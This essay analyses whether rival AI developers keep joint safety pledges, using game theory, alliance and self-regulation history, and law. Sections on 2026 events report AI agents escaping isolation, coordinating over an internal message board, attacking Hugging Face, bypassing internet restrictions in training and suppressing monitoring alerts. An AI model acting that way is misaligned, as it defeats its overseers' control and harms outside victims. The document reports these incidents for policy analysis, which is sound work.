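A lab that thinks its rival is equally likely to keep or break its promise will break its own promise at L = 25 and keep it at L = 40, even though its opinion of the rival hasn't changed.

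Fear can also change that opinion. An accident that everybody sees raises L for the lab, and the lab knows it has probably raised L for its rival too. Aumann's objection has less force here because, although a rival that means to break the pledge will still make it, the lab now bases its expectation more on the accident than on the promise. Once each lab expects the other to keep the pledge, neither gains by breaking it.

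The last column assumes that four rivals decide independently and that a breach by any of them does as much harm as a breach by the single rival in the game. Under those assumptions, a crowded market makes trust much harder. But companies that fear the same thing don't decide independently. If all four always made the same choice, 25% would again be enough at L = 40. A danger that every company recognises may therefore matter most in a crowded market.

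By the same arithmetic, a lab that sees a 50% chance of its rival keeping its promise will go back to breaking its own if a quiet year lowers its L from 40 to 25.

### Why states ally, and why they stop

The idea that danger turns rivals into partners comes from the study of military alliances. Its best-known proponent in that field, the American political scientist Stephen Walt, argued in *Testing theories of alliance formation* (1988) that states ally against whichever state threatens them most, even if it is not the strongest. In 1950 the United States produced about 40% of the world's output and the Soviet Union 13.5%, yet Western Europe sided with the United States. In Walt's theory, a threat depends on a state's power, its nearness, its capacity to attack, and how others perceive its intentions.

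In *Why Alliances Endure or Collapse* (1997), Walt argued that states reconsider such partnerships when they no longer serve a purpose, because membership limits their freedom of action. Often the enemy has grown weaker or seems less hostile. Sometimes a member becomes able to defend itself alone, or grows so strong that its partners begin to fear it. Members may also come to doubt that their partners are able or willing to help. The coalition against revolutionary France dissolved after French victories in 1794 and 1795 convinced Prussia, Spain and others that further resistance was hopeless. Domestic politics can end an alliance even when the threat is unchanged, because new leaders may feel little duty to honour old promises.

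One of Walt's examples does not fit easily with the theory that fear is enough to hold an alliance together. Charles de Gaulle took France out of NATO's integrated military command in the 1960s, which strengthened his position at home. He could do this because the American commitment to the rest of Europe protected France anyway. France was free-riding, meaning that it enjoyed the safety others provided without contributing its own share.

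In the two-lab game, fear overcomes that temptation only because a lone breach raises the chance of disaster by 15 percentage points. Suppose a smaller lab's breach raised it by just 2 points and still earned the lab 3 in the market. Even if every other lab kept its promise, the smaller lab would do better by keeping its own only if its L exceeded 150. Companies behind the leaders may therefore share the fear but see little reason to act on it.

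Some alliances outlast the threat that created them. Walt credits strong leaders that contribute more than their share, permanent staffs and procedures, and a sense of common identity. He also warns that working institutions can hide an alliance's decay, because ministers may go on meeting and issuing statements while their interests drift apart, and nobody notices until the alliance has to act. The same caution applies to the regular meetings under the White House Accord.

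### How often allies kept their word

If a common enemy makes allies keep their promises, they should mostly do so when war comes. Researchers have tested this by counting how often allies kept their promises when a war required it, and their estimates range from about a quarter to three quarters of the time. *Measuring alliance reliability* (Storm, 2023), a study for the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, explains much of the gap.

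Alan Sabrosky's *Interstate Alliances* (1980) found that states joined their allies in war 27% of the time. But Leeds, Long and Mitchell (2000), in *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability*, pointed out that treaties often apply only to a particular enemy or region, and that some require no fighting at all. When they counted only the obligations that a war had triggered, they found that states honored them 74.5% of the time. Storm gives the example of the American promise in the Southeast Asia Treaty Organization, which covered only communist aggression, so the United States did not break the treaty by staying out when India fought Pakistan in 1971.

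Berkemeier and Fuhrmann's *Reassessing the fulfillment of alliance commitments in war* (2018) kept this approach, extended the data to 2003 and found that states fulfilled their alliance commitments in war 50% of the time.

| Study | What it counted | Period | Rate | Loss L at which that much confidence is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sabrosky | Whether states joined their allies in war | 1816–1965 | 27% | 39 |
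| Leeds and colleagues | Whether states did what the treaty required once its conditions applied | 1816–1945 | 74.5% | 24 |
| Berkemeier and Fuhrmann | The same, with later wars added | 1816–2003 | 50% | 30 |

The last column applies each rate to the two-lab game. It shows the value of L above which a lab would keep its pledge if it expected its rival to be exactly as reliable as allies have been. That value ranges from 24 to 39 depending on the study, a spread that covers more than a third of the range in which trust matters.

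Most of the fall between the second study and the third comes from wars after 1945. Storm's counts and percentages for defence pacts imply that allies honoured 36 of 59 commitments before 1945 and 6 of 43 afterwards. A newer paper, *What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?* by Chiba, Johnson and Leeds (2025), estimates that allies honoured about two thirds of their commitments overall across two centuries. It also finds lower reliability after the Second World War, particularly in alliances with several members, but attributes this to a small number of closely related cases.

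There are good reasons to think the later figures are too pessimistic. They exclude alliances that deterred every attacker, and Storm calculates that wars tested only 19% of the defence alliances active after 1945, compared with 53% of those active before. Berkemeier and Fuhrmann's data also count a promise as kept only if the ally joined the war itself, with at least 1,000 troops or 100 battle deaths. American military support for Taiwan in the 1958 crisis fell short of that and so counts as a broken promise, although the treaty left it unclear what the United States had to do.

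AI pledges are even harder to judge than treaties. Scholars disagree this much about treaties even though lawyers drafted the texts and wars tested them, so it will be nearly impossible to determine whether a developer has kept a pledge as vague as "we need to pace the frontier."

Allies have also usually accepted burdens to become allies. *Alliance Reliability in Times of War* (Leeds 2003) reports an argument from formal models that leaders who accept the burdens of an alliance are likely to fulfil it, because those burdens deter the half-hearted. Endorsing an essay on social media takes so little commitment that it deters hardly anyone. Researchers writing for IGCC, a University of California institute that studies conflict and cooperation, found that reliability depends more on the strategic situation and on opportunities to back out than on democracy or shared values. This finding is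 partly encouraging for rivals who dislike each other. It also suggests examining a company's opportunities to back out before its stated principles.

### A danger that the partners make themselves

The larger problem is that AI developers may not resemble allies. Walt defines an alliance by its commitment to mutual support against an outside party, and he says that an arms-control agreement is not an alliance. The danger in AI comes largely from the companies' own products, so a promise to hold back a model is much closer to a promise to build fewer missiles than to a promise to defend a neighbour.

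Fear works differently among AI labs than among military allies. An ally's new weapons make its partners safer, but a rival lab's new model may be the danger the other labs fear. A lab can also hide a broken promise more easily, because it can train a model for months before outsiders learn of it, whereas everyone can see when an ally stays out of a war. Fear makes a lab want its rivals to keep their promises, but it doesn't help the lab check whether they have.

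Success can also weaken an agreement. An enemy army stays on the border while an alliance deters it, so the reason for the alliance remains visible. But if AI companies slow down and accidents become rare, the evidence that frightened them disappears, and some will conclude that the danger was exaggerated. The agreement's success could then produce a shrinking threat, which Walt identifies as the most common cause of collapse.

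The companies have some outside enemies. Criminals misuse their models, and American developers worry about foreign governments. Willison (2026), a programmer who keeps a running record of the industry, quotes Amodei's warning in the summer of 2026 about authoritarian governments building AI systems "more powerful than those built by the US". Such a threat can unite American companies, but it gives them a reason to go faster. A chief executive who fears both a foreign lead and a runaway model, which are both shared dangers, has one reason to speed up and another to slow down.

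Walt mentions another arrangement, collective security, in which members promise to oppose aggression even by one of their own. That would suit a danger that comes from a member better than an alliance does. But it would require AI companies to act against an offender, and the founders of the Frontier Model Forum left open what would happen to a member that fell short.

### From the employees' letter to the essay

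Events between July and September 2026 fit the theory well, at least in what people said. Employees of companies that compete for the same customers signed a statement, *Pacing the Frontier*. Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to “deliberately pace” development* (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and the French company Mistral among them. By 2 August, Willison was quoting a figure of 1,324 signatories, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

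The letter's specific concern was that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and nobody can say how much that would speed up progress. thezvi notes that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter as companies. Their endorsement makes the letter better evidence of what the industry believes. It also means that their staff risked little by signing, so we can infer less from the number of signatures about how much anyone would give up. Altman said the day after publication that he had discussed the "need" to slow down, according to Axios.

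Amodei's essay of 12 September is better evidence that fear changes people's minds, because he had changed his own view on slowing down. Sharma (2026), in *From AI race to AI brakes*, recounts that Amodei saw little sense in a slowdown when others proposed one in 2023. Amodei wrote that the models of that time could not act coherently on their own or carry out serious deception or cyberattacks, but that the situation is now "totally different". He thought an extra year or two before AI reached what he called critical levels could substantially reduce the risk if developers spent the time on safety.

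Walt's ingredients of a threat are all recognisable here. The systems had become more powerful and better able to attack, the expected date of serious harm had moved to within a year, and the agents that escaped in July had behaved in ways nobody intended. If only market position mattered, it would be harder to explain why a chief executive with a leading model would reverse himself in public.

The replies came quickly. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, describes the four biggest labs endorsing a slower pace within nine hours. They endorsed rather different things:

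- Altman agreed on the need to "pace the frontier". The day after his promise on evaluators, he added that companies need not wait for an antitrust exemption or new laws before starting work, as The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* reports. Amodei had asked for antitrust waivers.
- Musk, beyond his three words of support, reshared an interview in which he had proposed that competitors review each other's models before release.
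- Hassabis said the essay pointed "towards the right path forward", in words that Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei's call to slow frontier development* quotes, and that details remained to be worked out. He connected it with his own plan for an industry standards body, which Sharma says would test frontier models before release.

Satya Nadella of Microsoft also backed the proposals, and spoke of building mechanisms "to make this more than just talk". Such mechanisms are needed, because nobody in these replies named a rate of progress, a date or a model to hold back. Apart from the offer on evaluators, the endorsements contain no promise specific enough for anyone to show that a company had broken it.

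### Who held back, and when

Several companies held back work or releases in 2026. After its agents escaped in July, OpenAI stopped training GPT-6 Astra for a little more than two weeks before releasing it to a limited group, according to The Indian Express. It also put its largest planned training run on hold while it added guardrails. In late September it suspended most other work on its most capable models after an agent in training bypassed restrictions on internet access, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI then abandoned the release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

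Anthropic's first pause came in the summer too. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reported the company's 30 July disclosure. A month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic said it had halted external cyber evaluations and had suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. It then paused the general release of new advanced models on 30 November.

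Meta delayed a model in its Muse series over safety and security concerns, even though Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry as a whole had no need to slow down. He implied this while disclosing the delay on 15 September, in remarks that ETV Bharat covered in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

None of these pauses was joint. OpenAI's pauses, and Anthropic's in the summer, followed failures by the company's own systems. A common danger should also make a company stop when a rival's system fails, because the next failure could be its own. But each company seems to have learned mainly from its own accidents. In the game's terms, an accident may push one lab's L above 60 for a few weeks, and the lab then holds back whatever the others do. That restraint is real, but it doesn't depend on trust between rivals and does little to create any.

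Meanwhile the endorsers kept launching models. Ten days after Altman's reply, OpenAI released two cheaper models, which *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna* described as "advancing the frontier on cost efficiency". The table shows the main launches from October onwards, based on OpenAI's list of releases and *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), a roundup by the technical website TecAdmin.

| Date in 2026 | Company | Launch | Source |
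|---|---|---|---|
| October | Google | Gemini 4 Argon | TecAdmin |
| 7 October | OpenAI | GPT-6 for all ChatGPT users | OpenAI |
| 26 October | OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Terra | OpenAI |
| 9 November | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2, and Mythos 5.2 for verified organisations | TecAdmin |
| 10–18 November | Google | Gemini 4 Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon | TecAdmin |
| 17 November | OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol | TecAdmin |

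Anthropic launched Fable 5.2, its new top model, on the day of the Paris Call. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra eight days later. *OpenAI lansează GPT-6.2 Astra și Sol* (2026), from the Romanian site Playtech, points out that this was less than two months after OpenAI gave up GPT-6.1 Astra on safety grounds. In ordinary competition for customers, OpenAI advertised the new model as 5.5 points better than Fable 5.2 on a test of professional tasks, at 5% of the cost.

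These launches don't prove that anyone broke a promise. Amodei had asked developers to slow down when safeguards could not keep pace, and OpenAI could answer that it withheld one model and released the next with additional safety measures. Some of the new models are mainly cheaper versions of existing ones. A company might also sell more models while improving its best one more slowly. But without a stated rate of progress, nobody can tell whether the companies moved more slowly in the autumn of 2026 than they otherwise would have.

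Anthropic's November pause is the most promising case for the theory. The company said it was pausing to improve safety, and pausing general releases gives rivals an opening in the market. But the pause came three weeks after Fable 5.2 went on sale, when it was a smaller sacrifice than it would have been a month earlier. A matching pause by OpenAI or Google, if the company had not just had an accident of its own, would be stronger evidence that a common fear can hold rivals together.

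### The 2025 exchange of tests

OpenAI and Anthropic have completed one safety collaboration. In the early summer of 2025, each ran its own internal safety tests on the other's models, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed, and both published the results on 27 August. Anthropic tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, while OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.

Each company published some findings that were unflattering to itself. Anthropic reported that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were too willing to help with simulated misuse, but that o3 and o4-mini behaved as well as or better than its own models overall. OpenAI reported that the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, while its own reasoning models answered more often and made more mistakes.

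Relations between the two companies were poor at the time. Wired reported at the beginning of August 2025 that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to Claude for breaching its commercial terms, though Anthropic said it would still allow access for safety evaluations. The exchange survived that quarrel, which is some evidence that rivals can cooperate on safety while fighting over other matters.

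The exchange also required little sacrifice. The models were already public, neither company delayed a launch, and each would have noticed at once if the other had failed to publish. In the game, this is like reducing the market gain from breaking a promise. If that gain were 0.3 instead of 3, a lab would keep its promise at any L above 6, however little it trusted its rival. So the companies didn't need much fear to keep their agreement, and the exchange can't show what fear would achieve if cooperation required a larger sacrifice. Musk's proposal would come closer to testing this. Sharma reports that Musk wants developers to give competitors access to models before release, and a company that agreed would be showing its rivals what it was about to sell.

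## The case for inspection and penalties

Pledges also have to hold among companies that have little fear of a disaster. At L = 10, when a disaster would cost a lab only twice what it earns from an evenly split market, both labs in the two-lab game break their pledges, however much they trust each other. Advocates of inspection accept this and try to change the consequences of a breach. If someone will probably notice a broken pledge, and the lab then loses more than it gained, even a lab that does not fear a disaster or care about honesty will keep its pledge.

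### How the risk of being caught changes the game

Suppose the two labs play the game repeatedly. With L = 10, each lab earns 4.8 per round if both keep their pledges and 2.8 if both break them, while a lone breaker earns 6.3. Each lab keeps its pledge until it catches the other breaking, after which both break for good. A breach is detected in the round it happens with probability d. Each lab values a payoff in the next round at δ times the same payoff now, where δ is between 0 and 1.

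Breaking for one round brings in 6.3 − 4.8 = 1.5 more. If the breach comes to light, the lab gets 2.8 instead of 4.8 in every later round, so it loses 2 each time. Weighted by δ, those losses add up to 2δ + 2δ² + 2δ³ and so on, which equals 2δ/(1 − δ). The lab does at least as well by keeping when the expected loss covers the gain:

d × 2δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 1.5

d ≥ 0.75(1 − δ)/δ

A lab that plans to keep breaking its promise until it is caught faces the same condition, because it has the same choice in every round. At δ = 0.9, catching about 8% of breaches is enough to deter the lab. At δ = 0.6, the inspector has to catch half. Below about δ = 0.43, even certain detection doesn't deter the lab, because it gives too little weight to the future.

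The weight δ depends on a lab's patience and on whether it expects another round. If the race has a 10% chance of ending after each round, δ cannot be above 0.9, and if that chance is 40%, δ cannot be above 0.6. Members of a cement cartel usually expect to sell cement for decades, but the leading AI companies believe they could be close to automating their own research. A lab that expects the race to end within a year has little to fear from retaliation after that. The belief that automation is close therefore makes a slowdown seem urgent while weakening the threat of retaliation that could sustain it.

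Retaliation has another drawback here, because a lab punishes the other by racing again. When both labs go back to breaking their promises, the chance of disaster in each round rises from 2% to 22%, and people who had no part in the dispute bear most of that risk.

Fines work better on both counts. If a regulator collects a fine F as soon as it catches a lab, the condition becomes d × (F + 2δ/(1 − δ)) ≥ 1.5. The table assumes that δ reflects only the chance of another round:

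| δ | Rounds the lab expects, counting this one | Detection needed without a fine | Detection needed with a fine of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 8% | 7% |
| 0.8 | 5 | 19% | 14% |
| 0.6 | 2.5 | 50% | 25% |
| 0.4 | 1.7 | Not possible | 35% |

The fine makes a large difference in a short race but little in a long one. A fine of 6 with a 25% chance of detection would be enough even in the last round, without any retaliation from the rival. But the fine has to arrive quickly. If a lab has a discount factor of δ = 0.6, a fine of 3 that arrives four rounds late deters it only as much as an immediate fine of about 0.4.

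### When an honest lab looks guilty

The argument so far assumes that an alarm always means a real breach. Edward Green and Robert Porter dropped that assumption in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (1984), which models a cartel whose members can see the market price but not each other's sales. A low price may mean that somebody is cheating or only that demand is weak. If the members ignored low prices, cheating would go unpunished, so they respond to any sufficiently low price with a price war of fixed length and then go back to cooperating. In the model nobody ever cheats, but weak demand still sets off price wars.

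AI companies would face the same uncertainty under an agreement to slow down. When a rival's model suddenly improves, the rival may have broken the agreement or may have had a good idea. Suppose that δ = 0.9, each round has a 5% chance of a false alarm, and any alarm ends cooperation for good. To deter a breach, the chance that it sets off an alarm must then be about 17%, compared with 8% if there were no false alarms. The required chance is higher because a breach is deterred only by how much it raises the risk of an alarm, and because labs have less to lose by ending cooperation that may collapse anyway. Even if both labs keep their pledges, their agreement has a 40% chance of collapsing within ten rounds.

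Green and Porter's limited price wars do less damage after a false alarm, but they also deter cheating less. Better evidence avoids that trade-off. An inspector with access to training records can tell whether a developer's progress came from a clever idea or a hidden training run, which nobody can do by comparing test scores from outside.

### Two industries that policed themselves

The chemical and nuclear industries both set up self-regulation after a disaster, and the results differ enough to suggest what inspection adds.

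In 1984 a gas leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The main American chemical trade association responded at the end of the decade by requiring every member to adopt Responsible Care, a set of codes on pollution, plant safety and relations with neighbours. Members assessed their own progress. The association could expel companies that ignored the codes, but it did not expel any.

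In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox compared members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program, with other chemical firms, using the emissions that American factories must report to the federal government. Firms that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to join. Emissions fell across the industry, but members improved no faster than non-members, and on some measures more slowly. King and Lenox concluded that such programs are hard to sustain without explicit sanctions, because a company can benefit from the reputation of membership without doing what members promise.

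Later research partly confirmed this. In *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013), Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger estimated that joining the scheme raised a plant's toxicity-weighted air pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants outside it. But in a companion paper, *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013), they found that joining cut the likelihood of accidents by about two thirds. The likely explanation is that an explosion damages the company's own plant and makes the news, while steady pollution mostly harms other people. The code, though unenforced, may have helped firms do what was already in their interest.

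American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The title of Joseph Rees's study of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), refers to the operators' shared risk that another serious accident at any plant might close them all. INPO sends teams that include experienced staff from other companies to every plant. It grades each plant and, at an annual meeting, shows the chief executives how their plants compare. The public does not see the grades, but the industry's insurer does, and a bad grade can raise a company's premiums.

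Rees's account of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows the limits of peer pressure. INPO criticised the plant's management for years without much effect. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the company a scathing assessment, and within months its two top executives had left. Rees compared the regulator to a gorilla in the closet and concluded that INPO's influence depended on it.

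| | Responsible Care in the 1990s | INPO in its first decade |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Firms in the main trade association | Every American nuclear operator |
| Who checked | The members themselves | Visiting teams, partly from other plants |
| What rivals learned | Little about any one member | How INPO graded each plant |
| Cost of failing | Expulsion, which did not happen | Shame before peers, dearer insurance, the regulator's attention |
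| Competition between members | Strong | Weak, since most had regional monopolies |
| Result | No faster fall in emissions than among non-members | Emergency shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor a year to about one |

INPO's record is impressive, but it is hard to tell how much of it is due to INPO. Every operator joined, so there are no non-members for comparison, and the regulator tightened its own rules over the same years. The operators also had less reason to cheat than AI companies do. They sold electricity in different regions, so they lost little by sharing what they knew, and an accident anywhere threatened all of them. In the two-lab game, this corresponds to a small gain from breaking a promise and a high L. AI companies might build an equally good inspectorate and get less from it, because they compete for the same customers.

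### What outsiders can see inside an AI company

Inspectors matter most where nobody else can see a breach, and AI pledges vary a great deal in this respect.

| Breach | Who can notice it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing a model after promising to hold it back | Anyone | At once |
| Failing to publish a promised framework or test report | Anyone who checks the deadline | Within days |
| Adding far more computing power than agreed | People who study power supplies and satellite images | Within months, though they cannot see what the chips are doing |
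| Continuing to train during a declared pause | Staff, and perhaps a cloud provider | Possibly never |
| Skipping tests or leaving monitoring off | Staff | Often only after an accident |
| Letting AI agents escape during a test | The victims, if they look | Days or weeks later |

The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, shows how long the last two can stay hidden, even from the company. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's restructuring, compiled a timeline from the company's disclosures and other reports. Agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had been using an internal message board since 12 May. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to a cybersecurity evaluation but advised that it did not need to be stopped. The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and the company resumed its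 evaluations three days later, after a patch. OpenAI's programs for monitoring the models' written reasoning did not run on the evaluations involved. The company learned that its own agents were responsible only after Hugging Face raised the alarm.

An inspector on site in June might have asked why nobody had stopped the evaluation, or might have missed the significance of the message board, as OpenAI's own staff did. An inspector's tools can also fail, because an AI system, unlike a nuclear reactor, can tamper with the instruments that monitor it. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) notes that in October OpenAI reported finding internal agents able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off.

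Companies have disclosed more under legal compulsion than they volunteered. OpenAI told California's attorney general that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that the company reported these cases itself and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The figure still suggests that counting only publicised incidents would badly underestimate how often controls fail.

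### A standards body without a regulator behind it

The leading developers have proposed their own inspection body, an idea that grew out of Hassabis's July 2026 plan for a testing body. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported that OpenAI had confirmed on 15 September that it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google. Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027, without government oversight.

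Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to create a body provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Its rules would cover pre-release tests, the reporting of safety incidents and the certification of outside auditors, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). The companies have not said what the Authority could do to a member that failed to meet its rules. Confirmed reports describe only a plan, though one news aggregator has claimed that the Authority has already launched.

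The companies took the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) as their model. FINRA is a private body funded by the American brokerage firms it supervises, but federal law gives it power over them. A firm that deals in securities with the public must generally belong to FINRA, so expulsion can end the firm's business. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, oversees FINRA and can overturn its decisions.

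The Standards Authority would have neither support. According to Stan, the companies first wanted federal oversight, but a draft White House order failed to win enough backing within the administration. A member facing a heavy penalty could then leave, so no penalty could hurt a company more than leaving would. Leaving might do substantial harm if insurers, government buyers or large customers insisted on certification, much as INPO's grades affect insurance. Otherwise the Authority would be more like Responsible Care with better inspectors. Even that would be an improvement, because inspectors who publish their findings can give customers, courts and rivals information to act on.

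### How a voluntary promise becomes enforceable

A company's promise can have legal force even without a contract. The oldest basis for this in American law is the ban on deceptive business practices, which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces nationally. Under the FTC's 1983 policy statement, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices. The claim must be true even if the company was not required to make it.

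Facebook's case shows that the FTC can penalize broken promises heavily, but slowly. In 2011 the FTC accused the company of breaking its own privacy promises, and Facebook settled by accepting an order on its future conduct, without paying a fine. In 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that order.

The rule is harder to apply to safety pledges than to privacy policies. A promise to a government about biological weapons may not affect anyone's choice of chatbot, so it is harder to show that the promise was material. A company can also change its policy openly before it acts on the change, as Anthropic did when it dropped its promise to pause. It is hard to see whom that change deceived about the company's later conduct.

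OpenAI's restructuring produced firmer obligations. The company began as a non-profit, and to turn its business into a public benefit corporation it needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware not to object. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025) says that a year and a half of investigation and extensive negotiations secured concessions on safety and on the use of charitable assets. Not For Private Gain counts 20 concessions across the documents for the two states. When the new corporation's directors decide on safety and security, they must consider only OpenAI's mission of benefiting humanity, not shareholders' profits. A safety committee of the non-profit's board can require the company to halt a release.

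The committee has used its authority. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in the trial between Elon Musk and Sam Altman that it had twice formally requested a delay to a model, and that nobody had objected. This is some of the better evidence that an enforceable promise changed what an AI company did, although the public does not know why the committee intervened or how long the delays lasted. OpenAI has been slower to meet other parts of the agreement. Kolter was the only non-profit director who did not also sit on the corporation's board. OpenAI had to appoint a second such director within a year, but had not done so after ten months. The campaign also found no public sign that the committee had staff of its own.

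A statute can also give force to promises that a company writes for itself. Under SB 53, the Californian law on safety frameworks that took effect in January 2026, a large developer that does not follow its own published framework faces penalties of up to $1 million per violation. OpenAI responded in May with a new document, the Frontier Governance Framework, written for this law and for the European Union's code of practice. Not For Private Gain calls it a watered-down version of the company's voluntary Preparedness Framework:

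| | Preparedness Framework (voluntary) | Frontier Governance Framework (enforceable) |
|---|---|---|
| Model reaches a critical level of capability | OpenAI stops further development | No such commitment |
| Outside testing | OpenAI works with third parties | OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input" |
| Models used only inside the company | Covered | Largely not covered |

Anthropic had already written a thinner document for the same law, as Gallagher complained. When the state enforces whatever a company chooses to promise, the company has good reason to promise less. The sceptics' point about shallow treaties therefore still applies even with penalties, unless someone other than the company also decides what the promise must contain. A $1 million fine would also hardly matter to OpenAI or Anthropic. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports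 that California attracted $366 billion of AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to those two companies.

Audit laws can close a different gap by requiring an outside check. SB 53 makes large developers disclose the extent to which they used outside assessors, but does not require them to hire any. New York City went further in 2023, when it began enforcing a law requiring employers that use automated hiring tools to commission an annual bias audit and publish a summary. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) examined 391 employers and found published audits at only 18. Employers have wide discretion to decide whether the law covers their software, so a missing audit does not prove a breach, and the duty to be audited has little force.

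California's suit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November 2026, is the most direct attempt so far to hold an AI developer to its safety statements. In the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state alleges that OpenAI misled the public by saying it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, in environments secure enough to contain them. According to the state, OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies and kept testing when it had evidence that its safeguards were inadequate. If a court agrees, the broken assurances would violate California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices.

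OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the suit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. He said OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards, published technical and independent reports on the incident and cooperated with the attorney general. The state disputes that OpenAI cooperated, and alleges that the company answered its subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. No court has ruled on either side's claims.

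Florida had already sued OpenAI and Altman for deceptive practices, but over how the company marketed ChatGPT to the public, including children (Florida Attorney General, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). Four days before California filed, the advocacy group Public Citizen and three other organisations sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the same Californian law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) covers incidents at more than one company, so it is less open to Pusateri's objection. But private plaintiffs under that law must show that they lost money or property, which the attorney general does not have to do.

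California is asking for civil penalties, an order to change OpenAI's practices and the surrender of any profits from the alleged misconduct. The penalty is $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation, the two named defendants would owe $400,000 together. But in a 1973 case against encyclopaedia sellers, California's Supreme Court counted one violation for each person misled. By that count, a million misled customers would mean $2.5 billion per defendant. Surrendering profits would not deter anyone by itself. In the two-lab game, a lab that has to return its extra 1.5 only when caught still gains on average. An order to stop unsafe testing could matter more than penalties or surrendered profits, because it would take effect during the race.

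Deception law has the unwelcome side effect of exposing companies that make detailed safety promises to liability while sparing those that say nothing. California's second claim against OpenAI avoids this problem because it does not depend on what the company promised. It alleges that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, meaning conduct that endangers a community or a considerable number of people. If the claim succeeds, a developer that made no promises but tested just as carelessly would also be liable.

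### Who pays the inspector

The case for inspection assumes that inspectors report what they find. The usual objection is that they depend on the companies they inspect for money, access and future work. This objection applies to the White House Accord. According to CNA, the signatories agreed on 3 December to hire an external auditor by the end of the month, so each company will choose and pay its own. OpenAI has also tied its work with four outside evaluators to the Accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The terms of the evaluators' access will affect how freely they can report.

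A field experiment in Gujarat, India, tested almost exactly this arrangement. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan found in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013) that auditors whom the factories chose and paid kept reporting emissions just below the legal limit, when the true figures were usually higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other engineers repeat some of the measurements. Those auditors were 80% less likely to pass a factory that was over the limit, and the factories then cut their pollution.

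Industry money was not the main problem, then, since the same auditors reported honestly once the factory could no longer hire or dismiss them. INPO, which its members fund, supports the same conclusion. Hassabis expects most of the money for a standards body to come from industry, because large-scale testing needs expensive staff and computing power. If companies paid into a common fund and the Standards Authority assigned the auditors, the arrangement could be more independent than the Accord's, even without government backing. The founders would also have to give up control over who runs the Authority and what it publishes, and they have not said whether they will.

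Public inspectors can be too lenient as well. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten almost through the reactor's steel lid. Neither INPO nor the federal regulator had noticed the damage. The regulator had wanted to close the plant for an inspection by the end of 2001 but let it run into February. Its inspector general later found that it had done so largely to spare the owner the expense.

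## The case that joint safety pledges protect the leading companies

Whoever runs a standards body helps decide how much it costs to comply with its standards, and some critics suspect that the leading developers want that power more than they want safety. These critics expect the companies to keep the joint pledges that are profitable, because shared safety rules burden smaller rivals and the developers of open models, whose weights anyone can download, more than they burden the leaders.

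### A charge from a rival and a regulator

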